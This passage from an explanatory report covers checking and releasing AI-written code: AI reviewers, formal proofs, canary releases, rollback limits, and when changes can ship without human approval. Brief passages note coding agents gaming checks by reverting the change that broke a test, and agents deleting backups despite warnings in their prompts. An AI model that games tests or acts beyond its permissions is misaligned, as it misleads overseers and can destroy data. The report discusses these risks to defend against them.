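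The judge ran on a fairly small model, and newer models are probably better. Anthropic's test on its own caching bug also suggests this, but it covered only one known fault. Li's judges, which included 2026 models, still accepted many of the failed patches they reviewed. An AI reviewer can be useful as an extra source of warnings, but none of these results justifies using one in place of tests.

### Formal proof

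All the methods so far try some inputs or rely on someone's judgement. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input. A common way to write the claim being proved is the Hoare triple, {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if condition *P* holds before the program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then condition *Q* holds afterwards. Proving that *C* finishes takes a separate argument.

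For the discount, *P* could be that the total is a positive number. *Q* could be that the price is 90% of the total if the total is over $100, and otherwise equals the total. A proof would rule out the "$100 or more" fault without anyone thinking to test $100. But this specification omits the once-per-customer condition, so the agent's first version, which also omits it, would be proved correct.

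If the shop adds the condition to *Q*, the proof fails and exposes the fault. But a proof about this one function still assumes that `had_discount` is accurate, and it isn't when a customer clicks twice and two servers look up the discount at the same moment. To cover that case, the specification would also have to describe the servers and the database.

Kang and colleagues place property-based tests between ordinary tests and proofs. Property-based tests cover far fewer inputs than a proof, but they work on more kinds of program and don't require specialised mathematics. Proofs make most sense for small pieces of code with exact rules and expensive failures, such as the calculation that priced a token at $1.12. Even a proof would have caught that error only if someone had written down that the price must include the value of ether.

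### Cost and independence

| Method | Main cost | Where the right answer comes from | Would it catch the missing once-per-customer condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Many extra test runs | The existing tests | No |
| Held-out tests | A second author | That author's reading of the request | If the author tests a repeat order |
| Property-based tests | Working out general rules | Whoever states the rule | If someone states it |
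| Comparing versions | People's time to judge differences | The old version, or the person judging | If the inputs include a repeat order |
| Known wrong patches | Collecting the patches | A fix known to be correct | If one of the patches has the same gap |
| AI code review | Dealing with false alarms | The model's reading of the request and code | Sometimes |
| Formal proof | Specialists' time | The specification | If the specification includes it |

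A method's independence depends mostly on where its definition of correct behavior comes from. If one agent writes the code, the rule for the property-based test and the specification for the proof, it can leave the same condition out of all three. The old version of the software is the most independent source in the table because it existed before the agent started work, but it doesn't show what a new feature should do.

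For new features, the easiest independent check may be a few examples from the person who asked for the change. A shop manager doesn't need to know how to program to write down what a customer should pay for a first order of $150, an order of exactly $100 and a second order of $150. Those three examples would have caught every fault in this section.

### Layered checks at Meta

Meta's repair system, which uses the AI judge, combines several of these checks. It starts when a test fails in code that engineers have already merged. A rule-based program finds the change that probably broke the test and passes the details to an AI agent. As the agent works on a fix, it gets results from the tests and from static analysis, which looks for mistakes without running the code. In trials on 123 past failures, this feedback raised the share of tests the agent could fix from 28.5% to 42.3%.

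A finished patch must make the failing test pass, satisfy the AI judge, and then pass the company's usual continuous integration before it goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer also receives a record of the agent's steps.

Between February and April 2025, 1,589 patches passed every automated check. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, or 31.5%. Not all of the other 880 were wrong. In a sample of 100 comments, 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. But reviewers also found patches that would have done harm. One would have removed a setting that a live program was still using, which the agent couldn't have known from the code it was given.

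An agent can often make a failing test pass by undoing the change that broke it. Meta added a check that measures how closely a patch reverses the earlier change and rejects nearly full reversals. Meta also began rerunning each test before the agent starts, to confirm that the test fails every time.

Maddila and colleagues' results show that human reviewers still had a lot to do after the automated checks. It's unclear which checks were worth keeping, because the researchers don't report how many bad patches each layer stopped or how many of the 405 merged patches later caused trouble.

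### Checking the checks

Meta's rerun is one form of the rule that a new test for a bug should fail before the fix and pass after it. Checking this takes one extra test run, and would have exposed many of the useless tests that Ceka and colleagues found, which passed on the faulty code too. The test also has to fail because of the bug, so a crash like the one that SWE-Factory counted as a failure doesn't qualify.

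To check a whole release process, a team can plant a known fault in a harmless change and send it through. This can reveal problems that examining the tests would not, such as a system that merges a change even after a check reports a failure. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which only records a rejection, from an effective gate, which stops the change. A team that has never seen its review stop a change may not know which kind it has.

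The same approach works for AI products. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition* plants faults that make a customer-support agent skip the identity check or reveal personal data. It first confirms that each fault changes the agent's behaviour, since altering an instruction may not affect what the model does. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) counts a planted fault as detected only if the agent's success rate falls by more than 10 percentage points and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 tasks, this requires more than five extra failures, so a fault that affects only a few kinds of request can go unnoticed.

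AI graders need a different kind of test, because a high rate of agreement with human experts can be misleading. Suppose a grader and an expert each pass 90 of 100 changes and agree on 90 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the grader did only slightly better than chance. Two graders that pass everything would always agree, even though neither can detect a fault. A random sample can also contain too few faults to be useful. If 2% of changes are broken, a sample of 100 will have about two, and missing one cuts the measured catch rate to 50%. The team should add more broken changes to the sample, then adjust for their true share when estimating how the grader will perform in normal use.

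The software that runs an evaluation can also be at fault. In Otterson's first comparison of critics from two companies, a limit on reply length cut off the wordier model's answers. As a result, the analysis seemed to show a difference between the critics, with odds of far more than a trillion to one against chance. No statistical test would have found the error, because the recorded results really did differ. Reviewers found it when they went back over the completed analysis.

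If a team plants 20 faults and its checks catch them all, the true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Real faults may also differ from the planted ones. Hamidi and colleagues found that tests that caught the usual planted faults often missed those made by language models, so a team that releases AI-written code should plant some of the mistakes its own agents have made.

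## What can staged release, monitoring and rollback catch?

Some broken changes will get past even good checks. A company can limit the harm they do by releasing each change to a few users first, watching what happens, and going back to the earlier version if something goes wrong. This works best for faults that appear soon after release and that a computer can count.

### How a staged release works

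Suppose the online shop handles a million requests an hour and has rewritten its checkout. Its release system installs the new version on a few servers, called canary servers, and sends them 1% of requests, from customers it picks at random. Each customer stays on one version, so nobody switches halfway through an order. A careful team compares the canary servers with freshly started servers running the old version, because servers are often slower just after starting than after running for days.

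The system compares the two groups on measurements such as failed requests, response times and crashes, using limits the team set in advance. If the new version crosses a limit, automatic rollback sends the canary's customers back to the old version and alerts an engineer. If it stays within the limits for a set waiting period, the system sends it 10% of requests, then 50%, then all of them. Anthropic promised such waiting periods after its Claude Code faults.

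Rollback is quick during a canary because most servers are still running the old version. After a full release, the system has to restore the old version and its configuration on every server. For an AI product, that means restoring the old model, prompt, tool definitions and settings together. If the shop restores its chatbot's old prompt but keeps the new model, customers get a combination that nobody has tested. If the shop rents the model and the provider has withdrawn the old one, the shop can't roll back at all.

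A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off while it runs. The shop can install the new checkout switched off, turn it on for its staff, then for 1% of customers, and turn it off within seconds if something goes wrong. This works only if the flag controls all of the new code. Code for a feature that was supposed to be off caused GitHub's merge queue to erase other people's edits. Flags also make testing harder, since ten of them allow 1,024 combinations and the team will try only a few.

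### What a canary can detect

Suppose a service receives a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the canary. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, the canary will return about 10 errors an hour. A new version that raises the failure rate to 0.3% will return about 30. If the system stops the release at 20 errors in an hour, it will catch this fault in the first hour about 98% of the time. It will also stop a sound version in about one hour out of 290, or about 8% of the time over a day of hourly checks.

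Rare faults take much longer to appear. If a fault affects one request in 100,000 and the canary receives 10,000 requests an hour, the chance that the fault appears at least once in the first hour is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or 9.5%. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 requests, which takes 30 hours.

| Share of requests on the new version | Requests per hour | Extra failures per hour if the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% | Time for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault |
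|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 30 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 | 200 | 3 hours |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000 | 36 minutes |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 18 minutes |

Even when the rare fault appears, the team may not notice it, because the canary will also record about 300 ordinary errors in those 30 hours. If the new error looks like the others, the team will see only a rise from 0.1% to 0.101%. Detecting that rise at this traffic would take about eleven months, by the same 95% standard and 80% chance of success as before. The team can detect the fault much sooner by grouping errors by type and setting an alert for any type the old version never produced.

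A 1% canary sends only a hundredth of the traffic to a bad release, but it reduces failures by a smaller factor because the errors take longer to detect. If the shop released the 0.3% version to everyone at once, errors would rise from about 17 a minute to 50, and monitoring could detect the increase within a minute. If rollback then took ten minutes, about 370 extra requests would fail. If a 1% canary ran for an hour before monitoring detected the problem, and rollback again took ten minutes, about 23 extra requests would fail, which is 16 times fewer. The canary's advantage grows if rolling back every server takes longer than rolling back a few.

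Canary releases are less useful to small companies. A shop with 1,000 requests an hour would need to keep half its customers on the new version for about 16 hours to detect the same rise. It may do better to have a few staff place orders on the new version first.

### Wrong answers that count as successes

The calculations above assume that a fault produces an error. The shop's first discount function charged too little without producing an error, so no limit on failed requests would have caught it, just as none would have caught the leap-year fault.

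Missing data can also go unnoticed. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps is a security product that companies use to investigate suspicious account activity. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026), a code change in February 2025 stopped some login records from reaching it, and Microsoft did not deploy a fix until 30 November. The records still existed elsewhere in Microsoft's systems, but a security team relying on this product could have missed a suspicious login because a missing record doesn't trigger an alert. Comparing the number of records sent with the number received can reveal this kind of fault.

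Other faults occur only under conditions that a short canary may not include. Claude Code's caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour canary made up of new sessions could not have shown it. A longer canary would have let the bug occur, but the program would still have reported no errors. Detecting either the shop's wrong prices or Claude Code's forgetfulness requires measuring the quality of the result.

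### A fault that lay dormant for three months

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the disruption to a dormant Windows defect on the gateway servers that connect customers to the service. The defect, which was not in the standard version of Windows, affected a configuration that Exchange Online used.

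The defect that caused Microsoft's global outage was introduced in July with a fix for an earlier problem. Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), says the fix was released in stages over several weeks and nobody saw any problems. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, so the release was successful by the usual standards.

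But under heavy load, the fix could make many processes on a server wait for the same resource. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this used up the server's memory and processing capacity. The problem was worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly load-tested weaker ones. Its test labs also used a different mix of traffic from production.

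Three ordinary conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams moved its traffic onto the same gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which Microsoft first attributed to an unrelated issue and later to planned maintenance. This loss would give each remaining server about 16% more work (1/0.86). Then North American traffic reached its daily peak.

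As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which soon stopped responding too. More than 80% were down in under two hours. If total traffic stayed the same, losing four in five servers would leave each remaining one with five times its normal load. Microsoft had divided its servers into separate units to contain such failures, but another fault let this one spread between them.

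A longer canary would probably not have helped. Each server in an ordinary canary gets its normal share of the work, so months of success are weak evidence that the servers can handle heavy load. Microsoft might have found the defect by sending a few of its newest servers far more traffic than usual, in a laboratory or in the live system with engineers watching.

Information Age reports that isolated servers began to fail in some regions after Teams moved its traffic, hours before the main outage. These failures may have been an early warning, but a company with a very large number of servers probably sees isolated failures often, so it isn't clear that anyone could have recognised them as the start of a larger failure.

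### Why Microsoft could not simply roll back

Engineers received a high-priority alert at about the time the outage began, but needed three hours to establish that servers were overloaded because so many others were down, rather than because traffic had surged. A fault that appears more than three months after a release is harder to trace to that release than one that appears within minutes, because the team has to consider everything that has changed in between.

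*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, as saying that the company's "normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags" could not quickly undo such an old change. (Flighting is Microsoft's term for releasing a change to selected groups first.) He doesn't say why, but returning a whole server to its July version would presumably have removed every other change since then, including security fixes.

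Engineers therefore wrote a new update that restored only the affected code. They began installing it at 7:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). They had to restart each affected server before and after installing the update. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. To prevent this, engineers took large groups out of service, sometimes more than half of a region, and updated them before letting traffic return.

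Jarmak explains that when a service loses capacity, customers' programs keep retrying their failed requests, and these retries compete with new requests for the remaining servers. She recommends limiting how many requests the recovering service accepts, spreading retries out at random intervals, and reserving some capacity for recovery.

Teams and the file-storage service OneDrive recovered sooner because they could move to other infrastructure. Exchange Online could not move "for scale reasons", according to a Microsoft explanation quoted by Office Watch, so a second gateway helps only services small enough to use it.

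Microsoft states in its report that AI tooling did not cause the change. Associated Press' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) reports that the company had already ruled out AI agents the day after the outage began. The outage is still relevant to AI-written code because a load test on the wrong hardware would have passed the same fix if an AI had written it.

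### Measuring whether the results are right

A business measure is often the simplest way to detect wrong answers. Suppose 30% of the shop's orders over $100 are first orders, and only those should get the discount. The agent's first version would give it to every order over $100. In a canary with 50 such orders, the shop would expect about 15 discounts and find 50. Anyone watching the number of discounts would see the fault within the hour, even though every order had succeeded.

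A stricter rule can catch much rarer faults. No customer should have two discounted orders, so the shop can search its order database every few minutes for customers who do, and trigger an alert if it finds even one. This would catch the double discount that occurs when a customer clicks twice, which is too rare to affect any average. Someone still has to think of the rule, as with property-based tests, and the search would miss customers who use a second account.

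Monitoring helps only if someone can act on it. Moonwell detected its wrong price but needed five days to correct it.

Support conversations are harder to judge by a fixed rule, so a company can grade a sample of them. Suppose the shop's chatbot normally succeeds in 80% of conversations and a new version succeeds in 77%. If the shop already knows the old rate accurately from past conversations, it needs to grade about 1,400 conversations with the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That takes a week at 200 conversations a day.

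The calculation assumes a perfect grader. Suppose instead that an AI judge accepts 90% of the successful conversations and 40% of the failed ones. It will accept 80% of the old version's conversations (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) and 78.5% of the new version's. The measured drop is half the real one, so the shop needs four times as many conversations, or four weeks of grading. For refunds and similar requests, the shop can check its payment records instead of using the judge.

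The shop should choose the conversations for this estimate at random. To find new kinds of fault, it can also read conversations that are likely to have gone badly, such as very long ones or those that ended in a complaint, but adding these to the random sample would make the chatbot look worse than it is.

### Slow decline

An AI product can get worse without a release. The provider may change the model, the documents a chatbot uses may go out of date, or customers may start asking about something new. A canary release can't detect any of this because there is no new version to compare with the old one.

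If the chatbot's success rate falls by half a point a week, the shop will probably miss the decline unless it compares each week with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous week. The same applies to a series of slightly worse releases.

The shop can narrow down the cause of a falling live success rate by giving the chatbot the same test questions every day. If the test score falls too, something about the chatbot has probably changed. If the test score holds steady, a change in customers' questions is a more likely cause. The shop has to keep the correct answers up to date, or a new returns policy will look like a fault in the chatbot.

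Rollback is often the wrong response to a slow decline in quality. If a chatbot is quoting last year's delivery charges, an older version will quote them too.

### Complaints and labels

Complaints can reveal faults that evaluations miss, but they are hard to interpret when different changes affect different sessions, as with Claude Code. The shop can help with this by labelling each request, and any complaint about it, with the software version, the flags that were on and, for a chatbot, the model and prompt.

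Suppose 1% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a faulty change triples that rate in the 10% of sessions that have it. The overall rate rises only to 1.2%, which a busy support team could easily mistake for chance. If each session is labelled to show whether it had the change, the team can compare the 3% complaint rate in sessions with the change to the 1% rate in the rest.

A second label can record who or what wrote each change. The shop can then check whether changes from one coding agent cause more trouble by comparing their incidents with those of similar changes from other sources.

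Labels are easy to lose, for example when a developer saves an agent's edits under her own name. Jarmak advises testing whether the record of a change's origin survives review and merging. To test this, a team can send a harmless labelled change through the whole process and check whether the label appears in the live system's records.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo any changes the new version made to the data. Suppose the shop's new checkout stores each customer's name in one field instead of two, and converts the existing records. If the shop rolls back the next day, the old version tries to read the two fields and fails on every order. Restoring a database backup from before the release would bring back the two fields but erase the orders placed since.

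The shop can avoid this by making the change in three releases. The first adds the new field and saves every name in both forms. The second reads the new field but still saves both forms. The third, a few weeks later, removes the old fields. Until then, the shop can go back one release at any time without losing data. This takes longer, and an agent told only to "store names in one field" might well make the whole change in one release.

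Rollback also can't recall messages that have already been sent. If a faulty chatbot emails 5,000 customers to promise free returns for 60 days, rolling back to an earlier version stops the emails, but the shop still has to decide whether to honour the promise. It could use the version labels to identify which customers to contact. A 1% canary would have limited the emails to about 50 customers.

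Payments are harder still, because the shop may not know whether one went through. Suppose its server asks the payment company to charge a customer and then crashes before recording the result. If the replacement server tries again, the customer may pay twice. Jarmak recommends saving the intended payment and a unique identifier before contacting the payment company, then reusing that identifier for any retry. The payment company can then recognise the repeat and return the first result. If the company doesn't support this, someone has to compare the shop's records with the payment company's.

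Dependent releases also limit rollback. Customers may have installed a new phone app that needs the new checkout, and the shop can't remove the app from their phones. If the shop restores the old checkout, the app stops working. Large systems have many such connections. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident that began on 30 September, in which some upgraded network gateways could not retrieve their configuration from the service that supplies it. Before rolling back one part of such a system, a team needs to know whether the old version works with the current versions of the other parts.

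An agent with broad permissions can also destroy the means of recovery. Jarmak discusses an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its recovery data. She recommends keeping the recovery path where a fault can't affect it. For example, the shop could deny its coding agents permission to delete backups, because an agent that is only warned in its prompt can still delete them.

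### When the release system fails

People sometimes skip the stages. In 2014, Microsoft released a patch to its Azure cloud service worldwide instead of in the usual small batches, and an unknown flaw in the software disrupted customers (Redmond Channel Partner, 2014).

The software that manages the stages can also be faulty. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft's explanation of an earlier outage. Changes normally pass through five groups of servers over several days, starting with one that holds no customer data. A dormant defect made the release system misread its instructions and send a change to all five at once. Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* includes a Microsoft update about another case, in which a defect let a faulty configuration change bypass the safety checks meant to block it.

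A company can test whether its staged release stops faulty changes by releasing a harmless one with a deliberate fault, such as a staff-only page that always returns an error. The release should stop at the first stage. If it reaches the second, the company has found a defect in its release system without harming customers.

### How much do these practices help?

Published outage reports are a poor guide to the value of staged release, because companies usually write them when safeguards have failed and seldom when a canary has stopped a bad release after 20 errors. The rollback surveys don't show that value either, because they count rollbacks without measuring how much harm each one prevented.

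Two Microsoft outages do give some idea of where the time goes:

| | October 2025, faulty configuration change | November 2026, dormant defect |
|---|---|---|
| From start to detection | Within 20 minutes | Alert at about the start |
| From start to repair | 3 hours, when manual recovery began | 15 hours, when engineers began installing the fix |
| From start to end | About 8 hours | Almost 24 hours |

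The 2025 times come from ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, and the 2026 total comes from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Faster alerts would have shortened each outage by at most about 20 minutes. The age of the faulty change is one likely reason the second outage took so much longer to repair. But the outages also differed in scale and in the systems involved, so comparing them doesn't show how much time a quick rollback saves.

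Much of the detailed advice comes from practitioners. Jarmak's catalogue of practices draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, and she describes her suggested starting values for a new system as her own defaults, not measured effects. She also argues that a team can reasonably add a safeguard before anyone has measured how common the failure is. That makes sense for measures that take little effort, such as recording a version number, but a company would want better evidence before delaying every release by a week.

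A team could get that evidence by randomly assigning half of its releases to a one-hour canary and half to a 24-hour one, then counting the incidents after full release. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 4%, it would need about 6,700 releases in each group, which would take roughly nine months at 50 releases a day. Recovery time is much easier to measure. The team can deliberately roll back a working release during a quiet hour and time the recovery. It can also follow Jarmak's advice to interrupt a task at several points, including after a payment but just before the system records it, and check that the customer pays only once.

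## When should a change be released without human approval?

A canary limits the damage from a broken change, and rollback can often repair it, so a company may question whether a person still needs to approve every release. The protection it would lose by dropping approval depends on how its approvers work. Some read every line of an edit, while others glance at the test results and click a button.

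### Constraints in place of reading

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, which taught many programmers to write readable code. On 23 July 2026 he announced that he no longer reads the code his agents write. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes his reason: "That's the only way I can take advantage of their productivity." Martin instead subjects his agents to what he calls extreme constraints, including unit tests, tests phrased as plain-language examples, coverage and mutation testing. He has very high confidence in code that passes them all.

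Neither coverage nor mutation testing would have revealed that the shop's discount function lacked a once-per-customer condition. A plain-language example of a customer's second order would have, if someone had thought to write one.

Bouchery, who has also stopped reading his agents' code, bases his confidence on the specification (*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, 2026). Before his agent writes any code, it derives plain-language tests from the specification, and he pushes it to find as many unusual cases as it can. The agent then turns the tests into a script that queries the application without a language model, so no model can invent a passing result. Bouchery accepts that the result is only as good as the test. An agent that wrongly counts a shop's 30-day return period from the order date could still put that mistake into both the tests and the code. But a shop manager could spot it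 in a plain-language test, though probably not in the code.

In July Martin trusted the checks, but by September he largely trusted the agents instead, and he had still not gone back to reading code. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes him as saying that the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated". By "harness" he means the constraints around a coding agent, not the software that runs an evaluation.

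In the original example, 20% of all changes were broken, and 7.3% of those that passed the checks were. A better agent that breaks only 7.3% of its changes would release the same share of broken changes with no checks. With the same checks, though, the formula for the broken share of passing changes gives 2.4%. Better agents therefore justify dropping only the checks that cost more than they save.

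*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents built the same service with and without a harness. Some runs without a harness went wrong, but the experiment mainly tested whether a harness can make cheaper models reliable, so it doesn't establish whether one is worth using with the best models.

Martin's own experience is hard to assess because, as Fowler complains, his posts contain little detail. A developer's account of their own success can also leave out problems created for other people. Majors (2026), in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, recalls a conference talk about AI-driven rewrites that took weeks instead of a year. Some listeners hoped the recording would persuade their engineers to ship code without reading it. But the speaker's colleagues told Majors the same projects were "a horror show", and some teams were still cleaning up months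 later. This is one second-hand story about an unnamed company, but it is a good reason to ask for incident records.

### Is beating the human process enough?

Seemann concludes that a release process without human readers only has to be better than one with them. His first reaction to Martin was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but he then dismissed this as the reflex of an old programmer. He counts code review among the more effective ways to find bugs, but it has always missed some, and programmers who write tests first also forget cases. He sees no inherent barrier to a better process without human readers, though he doesn't claim that anyone has achieved one.

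That standard seems right, but few companies have the evidence to apply it. Google's developers revert AI-generated changes slightly less often than human-written ones. However, human reviewers had already raised nearly twice as many objections to the AI-generated changes, so the lower revert rate doesn't show what would happen without those reviewers.

Causing fewer faults isn't enough either, because some faults do far more harm than others. Seemann separates errors a company can correct, such as a misapplied discount, from those it can't, such as a fatal radiation overdose. Suppose people's changes cause ten faults a year that cost $1,000 each, while unreviewed agents cause only five, one of which costs $1 million. The agents would do about 100 times as much damage.

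Seemann also asks who would be liable, since a judge can sentence the person who signed off on a release but can't send a language model to prison. He compares this with Denmark's approval of Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026, which left the driver responsible, and he expects people to take that risk. An engineer who approves hundreds of changes without reading them would be much like an inattentive driver. Their approval would give the company someone to blame but wouldn't make its customers any safer.

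### How well people catch faults as volume grows

Human reviewers catch faults that automated checks miss, as they did in Meta's AI-written patches. But human reviewers also approved the Claude Code change that kept deleting the model's reasoning. Neither case shows what share of faults reviewers miss, and there is little direct evidence on how that share changes as their workload grows.

The review workload is growing at some companies. *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026* (Van Eyck, 2026) summarises industry reports that agents at the most advanced companies now open more pull requests than people do. The median company still spends only $12 per AI seat, so many reviewers probably face much less pressure.

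Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and 7.3% of the changes she sees are broken. With 40 changes a week, she can spend 15 minutes on each. If she catches half of the broken ones at that pace, about 1.5 a week reach users. If the volume triples to 120, she has five minutes for each change. If she then catches only a fifth of the broken ones, about seven a week reach users, almost five times as many as before.

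She could instead spend 15 minutes on each of the 40 changes that look riskiest and release the other 80 unread. This would catch more faults if those 40 changes, a third of the total, contained more than 40% of the broken ones. Even if they contained fewer, this could be worthwhile if their faults would do more harm than those in the other 80.

The catch rates here are assumptions, but there is some evidence that review weakens in practice. AI-assisted pull requests in open-source AI projects had a lower review rate, and changes in Meta's self-review trial had a higher revert rate. Sandle (2026), in *Checking, checking*, similarly warns companies not to treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard, based on a survey about AI-driven decisions in general.

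### What companies allow

In June 2026, VentureBeat asked organisations whether they would let an autonomous agent deploy a code or system change on automated evaluation results alone. It repeated the survey in July and August:

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it or are building towards it, all respondents | 66% | Not available | 47% |
| Allow it or are building towards it, organisations deploying agents | 66% to 75% | 75% | 56% |
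| Expect to keep human approval, organisations deploying agents | 22% to 25% | 20% | 42% |
| Fully trust automated evaluation | 5% | 13% | Not available |

The ranges for June are estimates because VentureBeat published that month's results as shares of all respondents, including the 12% who answered neither yes nor no. If none of that 12% deployed agents, excluding them raises the June figure from 66% to 75%. The June and July results are therefore probably consistent, and the drop came in August.

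The July sample had 108 respondents, and about 118 of August's 140 came from organisations that deploy agents. With random samples of this size, chance could explain a difference of about 12 points, but the drop was 19 points. Plumb also reports that the rise from 20% to 42% was statistically significant.

Among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, support for automated release fell from 88% in July to 61% in August. These respondents made up more of the August sample, but that can't explain the overall drop. Their support was above average in July, so having more of them should have raised the August figure.

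But neither sample was random. In the same month, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies seldom adopt tools that quickly, so August's volunteers may have come from different kinds of company.

If the drop is real, it seems to have affected plans more than practice. Between June and August, the share of all respondents already allowing such releases for low-risk agents fell from 34% to 27%, which could be chance. The share building towards them fell from 33% to 20%. The survey doesn't establish why, though Plumb notes that it came before Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September, so that call can't be the cause.

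In VentureBeat's June survey, only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated evaluation. That figure overstates their distrust, because the survey asked which limitation most reduced their trust, so anyone with even a small reservation fell into the other 95%. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026) reports a rise to 13% in July, which is a change from about 8 people to about 14. In a larger survey by *Harvard Business Review* and Workato, which sells integration software, 6% of more than 600 technology leaders fully trusted AI agents with essential business processes from start to finish (Fortune, 2025).

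A company that doesn't fully trust its automated checks can still reasonably release some changes without human approval, as long as those changes could do little harm. Companies also plan to keep using human reviewers. In August, 30% expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 21% for automated evaluation.

In VentureBeat's July results, organisations whose agents had passed an evaluation and then failed a customer were the most likely to be removing human approval, even though they trusted automated evaluation less than others did. Renascence's headline puts the share of these organisations removing it at 85%.

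The failures may not have caused the policy. Releasing changes without approval may instead have led to more failures, and organisations with many agents have both more chances to fail and more reason to automate. Human approvers may also have missed the same faults, which would make their approval seem less valuable. The survey can't separate these explanations because it asked about past failures and current policy at the same time. Only about 53 organisations had experienced such a failure.

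### Approval that depends on risk

A company can ask for human approval only for changes where a mistake would do serious harm. Forrester's *Trustworthy AI Won’t Scale Without A New Quality Playbook* recommends deeper human review for high-risk uses of AI and lighter controls for low-risk ones. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) argues that people can't review millions of minor decisions, and proposes reserving stricter controls for actions such as payments, data deletion and code deployment. But "code deployment" is too broad a category, since it includes both correcting a spelling and releasing a program that deletes customer records. Amazon's temporary rules instead targeted systems that directly affect shoppers.

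A rough calculation can help a company decide where to draw the line. Approval is worth its cost when

*q* × *h* × *L* > *r*

Here *q* is the chance that a change of this kind is broken despite passing the checks, *h* is the chance that the approver would notice, *L* is the loss that noticing would prevent, and *r* is the cost of the approval, including the delay. *L* is large when damage can spread to many customers or nobody can undo it. If a fault could ruin the company, the company should require approval whatever the result of the calculation, because an average loss is a poor guide in that case.

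The company can estimate *q* from how earlier changes of the same kind turned out. If 1,000 have passed the checks and none has later failed, the true failure rate is at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With only ten such changes and no failures, it could be as high as 26%. Rare kinds of change therefore take a long time to qualify for automatic release, and a new model or a weaker set of checks makes the old record less relevant.

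The record also has to include faults that produce no error. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were functioning, and 23% monitored whether the answers were right. A company in the first group could count months of wrong answers as successes and relax its approval rules on that basis.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI evaluation architecture* proposes permission levels that require more evidence as an agent gains autonomy. For each level, the company records the test data, the scoring rules, the scores and the person who granted permission. This partly answers Seemann's worry about liability, because that person takes responsibility for a rule they had time to examine rather than for hundreds of changes too numerous to review.

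### A text correction and a database migration

Suppose an agent corrects "free retruns" to "free returns" on the online shop's delivery page. The shop has released 1,000 such corrections without a failure, so *q* is at most about 0.3%. If a bad correction would cost $100, even a perfect approver would save at most about 30 cents per change on average. Two minutes of an engineer's time costs more than that, so the shop should release the correction automatically and keep the old text ready to restore.

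The shop still needs a reliable way to recognise a harmless correction. A simple program can check that an edit changes only the spelling of ordinary words on a web page, and send everything else to a person. Changing "30 days" to "60 days", for example, alters one character, but customers could hold the shop to the new promise. A one-word edit to the chatbot's instructions also needs more than a spelling check, because it can change what the chatbot does. The shop shouldn't rely on the agent's description of a change, because an agent that has misunderstood the change may also misjudge its risk.

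Suppose the agent proposes to move millions of customers' names from two database fields into one. The shop has done ten migrations without a failure, but that is too few to show that the risk is low, so it assumes a 5% chance of a fault. If a fault would cost $200,000 and an approver would catch 30% of such faults, approval saves an average of $3,000 (0.05 × 0.3 × $200,000), which is more than the $400 that half a day of an engineer's time might cost.

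The approver would learn little from reading the code about how it will handle unusual records. She should ask for a trial on a recent copy of the database, with record counts from before and after and a sample of customers who have only one name or several surnames. She should also ask for proof that the shop can restore its backup.

If the shop splits the migration into three releases, as described earlier, she can approve the plan once and let the first two go out when their checks pass. The third deletes the old fields, so she should approve it separately, after confirming that no program still reads them.
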